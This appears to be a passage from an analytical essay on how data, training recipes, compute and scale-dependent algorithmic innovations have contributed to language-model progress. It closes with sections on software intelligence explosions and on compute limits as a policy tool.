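Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public dataset and one published recipe for training an open model, meaning the network's design, the procedure for adjusting the weights and the training settings. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a fully open model. The oldest dataset had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest drew on scrapes of the whole web, filtered with a program trained to pick out useful text.

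Patel and Han trained a model for each of the 49 combinations at one compute budget, about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and measured how scores rose with compute at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They adjusted each model's size to suit its budget. They scored the models by their average on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice, because loss would have been a poor measure for models trained on different kinds of text.

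At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, while replacing the recipe cut it 3.7-fold. The two improvements also seemed largely independent. Patel and Han fitted a formula that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the data, and it explained 88% of the variation in the 49 scores. The other 12% includes random noise and any cases where a recipe worked especially well with particular data.

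The gains are less independent when measured in compute. If they simply multiplied, changing both recipe and data would cut the compute needed by:

12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44-fold

But Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, which over six years comes to:

1.57⁶ ≈ 15-fold

At this scale, better data thus gives a 12-fold gain with the old recipe but only about a fourfold gain with the new one. Averaging over the two orders in which the data and recipe could be changed, as Shapley values do, attributes about 72% of the combined gain to data in logarithmic terms.

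Patel and Han's largest budget was about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's, and they doubt that their result describes the leading models. Much research on recipes has made large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, and small runs gain nothing from this. Data selection may also matter most for small models, which have less room for useless text than large ones. Strict filtering would leave developers of large models so little text that they would have to repeat it many times. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports that the best web data quickly loses its value with repetition, so the right amount of filtering depends on the compute available.

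Larger experiments suggest that the benefit of good data does not disappear as compute grows. Researchers at Apple trained more than 500 models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP for *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They ranked web documents by their similarity to questions from standard tests and trained on the best matches. This took 4.7 times less compute than training on unfiltered data to reach the same performance, and 2.1 times less than training on an already well-filtered dataset. The method kept its advantage up to the largest budget, a thousand times Patel and Han's. The best filter did become looser, from keeping 3% of the text at 10²⁰ FLOP to 30% at 10²³.

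The Apple study also shows how much the measured value of data depends on the test. Models trained on text chosen to resemble particular tests did best on those tests, but lost some of their broader abilities. In Patel and Han's experiment, training on a dataset with many medical papers, legal opinions and computer code gave worse results than training on the 2019 web pages, probably because the tests contained little of that material. The datasets might have ranked differently on programming tests.

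Patel and Han did not test text written by AI systems, examples written by experts or data from new sources. Most of their datasets were different selections from the same archive of web pages, which limits how much better selection could help. They also did not study reinforcement learning, which they credit with many of the gains since 2024. Their combined gain of 1.57-fold a year is about half of Ho and colleagues' threefold estimate, so most of the progress in that estimate, measured on a logarithmic scale, might have other causes.

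### What this means for compute-centric forecasts

Doubling a model's training text doubles its training compute, so the growth in training compute since 2012 already includes much of the growth in data. To that extent, evidence that larger datasets helped does not count against forecasters who relied on compute.

Improving the data also takes compute. A language model that writes training examples uses compute for every token, and Apple's researchers needed hundreds of training runs to find out how well their filter worked. But it takes ideas and organisation too. Nobody could have predicted from the price of chips when Li would think of combining WordNet with Mechanical Turk, or when someone would realise that a face detector should also be trained on pictures without faces.

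Hardware extrapolations had no term for data. Cotra's dates, like Moravec's, did not depend on whether enough training examples would exist, although she counted the examples to work out how much compute they would require. This omission mattered little for language models, because people had filled the web with text for their own reasons. In 2009 Halevy and colleagues already put its size at a trillion pages. The forecasters had not predicted this supply, and their dates would have been too early if researchers had needed to pay for every page.

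Newer forecasts extrapolate effective compute and usually count better data as part of algorithmic progress. They therefore assume that data will keep improving at roughly its past rate. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers it quite plausible that data quality produced a large fraction of the measured efficiency gains. So far, developers have improved quality mostly by selecting the best human work or paying experts for more of it. Once training data is as good as the best people can make it, AI systems will have to produce something better themselves, which Forethought expects to be harder.

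If so, forecasts that extrapolate past efficiency gains predict progress that is too fast. Forethought still expects a one-time slowdown rather than a halt, partly because AI systems can already learn beyond human examples when a program can check their answers. It adds that data in many areas is already close to the best human level. If progress in those areas has not slowed, which Forethought finds plausible, the effect is probably small.

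## Can the effects of compute and ideas be separated?

Compute, algorithms and data often did not contribute to progress independently, though estimates that credit one share to compute and another to algorithms or data assume that they did. Some methods save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, and researchers may need a large computer to notice that such a method works. Engineers also often need new methods before they can use a larger computer.

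### Improvements that grow with scale

A scale-dependent innovation is an improvement whose compute-equivalent gain changes with training compute, usually by growing. Gundlach and colleagues came to this idea because they could not otherwise explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models. They began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference. A newer method of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer non-linearity gave a 1.17-fold gain.

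The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the transformer, gave a predicted total of 21.7-fold, but when the team compared a modern transformer with an LSTM directly, the gain was only 7.9-fold. They suggest the analogy of a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so testing it there would overstate the modern engine's advantage. Even with generous estimates from other studies for better data and other improvements the team had not tested, the total was about 76-fold, a tiny fraction of 22,000.

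The team then trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same web text, and fitted a power law in compute to the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9. The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute cut this part of the loss by 19% for transformers and 14% for LSTMs, so the gap between them widened. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

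They identified one other scale-dependent innovation, the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size to that of Hoffmann and colleagues. They calculated the gain from the Chinchilla formula, without running experiments. The two sets of advice work about equally well at the scale Kaplan and colleagues studied, but following the older advice wastes more compute as training runs get larger.

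Extending both results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, gives:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (better model size) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent innovations make up 88% of this reconstructed gain and about 72% of Ho and colleagues' larger figure. Better data or many small improvements might explain the remaining factor of 6.5.

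### Fast progress and no progress in the same models

If a gain grows with compute, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method an analyst compares with. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, transformers that use only some of their weights for each token. They assume that this design always halves the compute an ordinary transformer would need. If a company trains such a model every year, using more compute each time but the same method, the gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2, so progress is zero, while the gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year.

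Both figures are correct. The second one rises because an LSTM would fall further behind at each new scale, not because anyone has discovered anything. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar example, in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018. A study that measures progress over time would record:

10^(1/7) ≈ 1.39, or 39% progress a year

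By assumption, though, the algorithm stayed the same for all seven years.

This matters for forecasters who extrapolate a yearly rate of algorithmic progress, because part of that rate may continue only while training runs keep growing. It also means that developers with little compute have gained much less from new methods than the headline figures imply. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

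### How secure is the evidence?

The experiments were very small. The team trained on 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest LSTM run took roughly:

6 × (2.05 × 10⁷) × (8.2 × 10⁸) ≈ 10¹⁷ FLOP

The 352-fold gain applies to runs about 100,000 times as large. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called this "heroically extrapolating". Even the 29-fold gain requires extrapolating slightly beyond the tests, because the fitted line for the LSTM does not reach a loss of 4.4 until almost 10¹⁸ FLOP.

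Over such a distance, small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents a quarter smaller or larger, keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of it, so the size of the total is much less certain than their large share. The 3.7-fold gain from better model size was calculated with the Chinchilla constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. The corrected constants reduce it to about 2.4-fold, which barely changes the 88%.

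A more serious doubt is that the LSTMs may not have been tuned as well as the transformers. Gundlach and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each type of network, and confirmed that one layer worked better than two. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and the team found very little work on scaling LSTMs. The same effort might produce settings that steepen the LSTMs' curve. On a smaller scale, careful tuning has already let a standard LSTM beat designs that their inventors had presented as improvements.

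Earlier studies also give reason for caution. Hestness and colleagues found that better designs lowered the error without changing the exponent, and Bansal and colleagues reported little change in a 2022 study of translation. But Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs in models of speech. These results are compatible if only a few new designs change the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues' own data fit that pattern, because a transformer with its newer components removed had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's.

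The transformer's advantage therefore probably grows with scale, but nobody knows by how much at the scale of leading models. The total share of progress that depends on scale could even be higher than 88%. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute. The studies differ widely on its size, with one estimating a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

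### Dividing the credit

A simple example shows what scale dependence does to the question of how much compute and ideas each contributed. Suppose that a new method has no advantage at 10¹⁴ FLOP, and that its gain grows as the fourth root of compute:

gain = (compute ÷ 10¹⁴)^(1/4)

At 10²² FLOP the gain is 100. Researchers start with the old method and 10¹⁴ FLOP, and end with the new method and 10²² FLOP. The table gives the effective compute for each combination, measured against the old method.

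| Method | With 10¹⁴ FLOP | With 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 10¹⁴ | 10²² |
| New | 10¹⁴ | 10²⁴ |

Effective compute has grown by ten orders of magnitude. If an analyst credits the idea first, the idea gets none of that growth, because switching methods at 10¹⁴ FLOP makes no difference, and compute gets all ten orders. If the analyst credits compute first, compute gets eight orders and the idea gets the remaining two. The history and the numbers are the same in both cases, so the split depends only on which is credited first.

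Averaging the two orderings, as Shapley values do, credits nine orders of magnitude to compute and one to the idea. This is a reasonable convention because it treats both causes alike and the shares add up to the total. But the disputed two orders of magnitude exist only because the researchers had both the method and the compute, so no experiment could show that one belongs to each.

The average also depends on the starting point. If the researchers had started with 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the new method already has a gain of 10, effective compute would have grown by six orders of magnitude. The idea would be credited with one or two of those orders, depending on whether the idea or the added compute is counted first, for an average of 1.5. Its share of the growth would rise from 10% to 25%, although the method and the final model are unchanged.

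The average also doesn't predict what would have happened without one of the causes. The researchers would have lost two of the ten orders of magnitude without the idea, and all ten without the extra compute. These losses add up to twelve, more than the total gain, which is normal when each cause makes the other more effective. Someone deciding whether to fund chips or research needs to know these losses at the present scale, rather than each cause's share of past progress.

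OpenAI's recent fall in loss may be a real example of this. If gw is right that delayed research and larger training runs together caused it, some of the methods may have shown their full value only at the larger scale.

### Compute as a condition of discovery

Researchers also need compute to find a new method and persuade others that it works. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, Gwern describes a Catch-22. With the right techniques, researchers could have built impressive neural networks on the supercomputers of earlier decades, and the results would have justified the expense. But finding those techniques would have taken many failed runs on the same machines, which nobody would pay for. The field had to wait until computing was so cheap that people with almost no funding could afford to fail repeatedly.

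Gwern adds that experiments on small computers give misleading evidence about which methods are best. When compute and data are scarce, a program with built-in human knowledge usually beats a general one that has to learn everything. The general method looks useless, so it attracts little research and continues to look useless, even as it becomes cheaper to show that it works. This complements the bitter lesson, which says that general methods win as compute grows. Gwern's account also helps to explain the lack of "conviction" that Sutskever described, since it implies that the sceptics were reading the available evidence correctly.

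The experiments give some support for this. ReLUs, which were very useful in AlexNet, gave the 1989 digit network no substantial benefit. If the two lines fitted by Gundlach and colleagues are extended to lower compute, they cross at around 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would be better than the transformer. That figure is very rough, but the workstation that trained the digit network would have needed more than a year to do that much arithmetic, so a researcher who had thought of the transformer at the time might well have tested it and given up.

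Gwern goes too far in concluding that there is "no alternate history" in which neural networks succeed decades earlier. His argument explains why earlier success would have been difficult, but doesn't rule it out. A government that built supercomputers for weapons research could have given one to a few committed connectionists. Once computers are moderately fast, recognising a good idea can take little compute. The transformer was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at the smallest scales Gundlach and colleagues compared, where a run takes less than a hundredth of AlexNet's compute.

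Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute such discoveries have taken. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute used for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The experiments for the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs, roughly 80 times AlexNet's training compute but about an eight-thousandth of GPT-3's. A researcher limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips, could have developed around half of the innovations.

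These figures understate how much compute discovery required. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and later teams often had to test an idea again at larger scale before anyone relied on it. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. Barnett's count also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. The evidence suggests that researchers can often invent a method with modest compute, but need much more to learn which methods will matter in the largest models.

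### Chips that favour some ideas

Compute also affects which ideas succeed, because chips do some kinds of arithmetic much better than others. Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. A forecaster who measured only total computing capacity would have missed most of that difference.

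Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades. Hooker notes that most of the special-purpose AI machines built in the 1980s and early 1990s favoured programs based on logic, as did the field's main programming languages, Lisp and Prolog. The advantage has since shifted to neural networks. Developing a new chip takes two to three years and typically costs $30 million to $80 million, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers. Hooker cites the capsule network as a recent method at a disadvantage. It is meant to help vision programs represent how an object's parts fit together, and it runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other AI chips.

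The transformer benefited in the same way. An LSTM reads a text one token after another, while a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which keeps a GPU's many units busy. Gundlach and colleagues counted FLOP rather than hours, so their comparison leaves out this advantage. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead developers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion models, which might prove better in the long run.

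Hooker admits that this possibility is hard to test, because nobody can observe how capsule networks or any other neglected idea would have done with chips designed for them. Some neglected ideas were probably just worse. But the argument undermines a simple reading of the record, in which faster hardware arrives and the best ideas then succeed. Part of the superiority that analysts measure in a method may be due to the money chip makers have spent on making it fast.

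### Ideas that make more chips usable

The growth of training compute depends on ideas. Ten thousand chips do not automatically train a model ten thousand times as fast as one chip. Engineers have to divide the model and its data among the chips and keep them from spending most of their time waiting for one another.

Nine of the 36 innovations Barnett studied took a negligible number of operations to develop, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without a full training run. Some still needed a great deal of hardware. ZeRO, a method for sharing a model's memory requirements among many chips, took almost no FLOP by Barnett's count, but its inventors tested it on hardware about 600 times as fast as that used for the transformer. Another method, FlashAttention, moves less data in and out of a chip's memory. It made some training runs three times as fast without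 reducing their FLOP.

Analysts can easily double-count or miss the engineering work that keeps chips running efficiently. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical company whose chips run at 60% of their peak speed. When the company buys more chips, communication between them becomes a problem and the figure drops to 40%, until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers might call this a 1.5-fold improvement in their methods. An outsider would see only that the company had more chips and used them as well as before, and would attribute the whole increase to compute. Multiplying the engineers' 1.5 by the outsider's figure would count the same gain twice.

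Most studies follow the outsider's method and count the FLOP a training run used. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute at the frontier therefore includes an unknown amount of engineering progress. Attributing that growth to chips and budgets alone credits hardware with some progress that came from ideas. Scale-dependent gains can lead to the opposite error, where the contribution of compute is partly attributed to ideas.

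### Could automated research accelerate without more chips?

These links matter most for the debate over a software intelligence explosion, in which AI research would accelerate itself on a fixed stock of chips. Kokotajlo thinks this is likely, and Erdil doubts it. In most models of this process, the outcome depends on the returns to research. Returns are greater than 1 if doubling all the research done so far would more than double the efficiency of AI software. Progress then accelerates, whereas it fades if efficiency would less than double. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho reports that published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

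Scale dependence is a reason to lower them. In the models, past efficiency gains come from research, or from research and the compute for experiments. If much of the gain came from applying the transformer in ever larger training runs, research contributed less than it does in the models, and a fixed stock of chips would remove one source of progress. In the example above, researchers who already have the new method and can never exceed 10²² FLOP get no further gains from it. Forethought, working from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, calculated that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the progress at constant compute came from the switch to the transformer.

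Other considerations support the opposite conclusion. Many estimates of the returns assume that efficiency improves threefold a year. Ho's own guess is tenfold, which would raise those estimates several times over. Better training data and reinforcement learning may also depend less on larger training runs. Forethought adds that if new methods can be discovered only at certain scales, past progress at small scales is a poor guide to what AI researchers would find at much larger ones. If an explosion began after another large expansion of computing, they might have many unexplored methods to draw on.

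Experiments are a separate constraint, since automated researchers must test their ideas on the same chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula in which labour and experimental compute matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

Better methods are only one source of progress, so Cotra estimates that they must have improved two to three times as fast as before to produce the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic. If compute for experiments stays the same, labour must increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve.

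If Cotra is right, a shortage of compute weakens the effect of automation without stopping it. But the formula assumes this, because it lets enough extra labour make up for any shortage of compute. If some ideas can be shown to work only in a very large run, no amount of labour can replace that run. Anthropic was also buying far more compute at the time, so its experience does not show what would happen with a fixed supply. After studying the question, Ho thought an explosion less likely than he had before, though he still gave about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year.

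### Would limits on compute slow algorithms?

Some proposals for controlling advanced AI would limit the size of training runs or the number of chips a developer may use. Critics object that such limits would soon become ineffective, because better algorithms would let developers do more each year with the permitted compute. Barnett finds that about half of the 36 innovations he studied would have been possible under very strict limits. He concludes that limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would need other measures as well. He draws the same conclusion about American restrictions on chip exports, because rival countries already have enough hardware for research on algorithms.

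Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to have a larger effect. If the most valuable methods help mainly in large runs, stopping the growth of those runs would also slow measured algorithmic progress. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett counted which methods researchers could have invented, while Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much the methods helped. In the example above, researchers limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP could still discover the new method, but its gain would be 10 instead of 100.

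Forethought thinks this makes a fixed limit on training runs more useful than its supporters had assumed. One proposed international agreement would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict research on algorithms, partly because the compute needed for a given ability has been falling threefold a year. If much of that fall depended on growing runs, it should slow once the limit takes effect, which would weaken the case for restricting research. The opposite policy, letting training runs grow while holding back algorithms, would be harder to carry out, because larger runs make a good method's advantage so obvious that even a clumsy version would stand out.

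A limit could be less effective than this suggests, for two reasons. Researchers who could not use large runs would look for methods that work well in small ones. It is hard to predict from past progress how many they would find, because leading developers have never had to search under such a restriction. Some improvements, such as strict filtering of the training data, may also help small runs more than large ones, and developers under a limit would still get the full benefit of these.

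Discovering new ideas may also take more compute over time. Barnett found that, among innovations that needed a measurable number of operations, the compute used in the original experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation will use 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, on hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A compute limit that would have permitted half of the past discoveries could then exclude most new ones, unless researchers have been using more compute simply because they had it.
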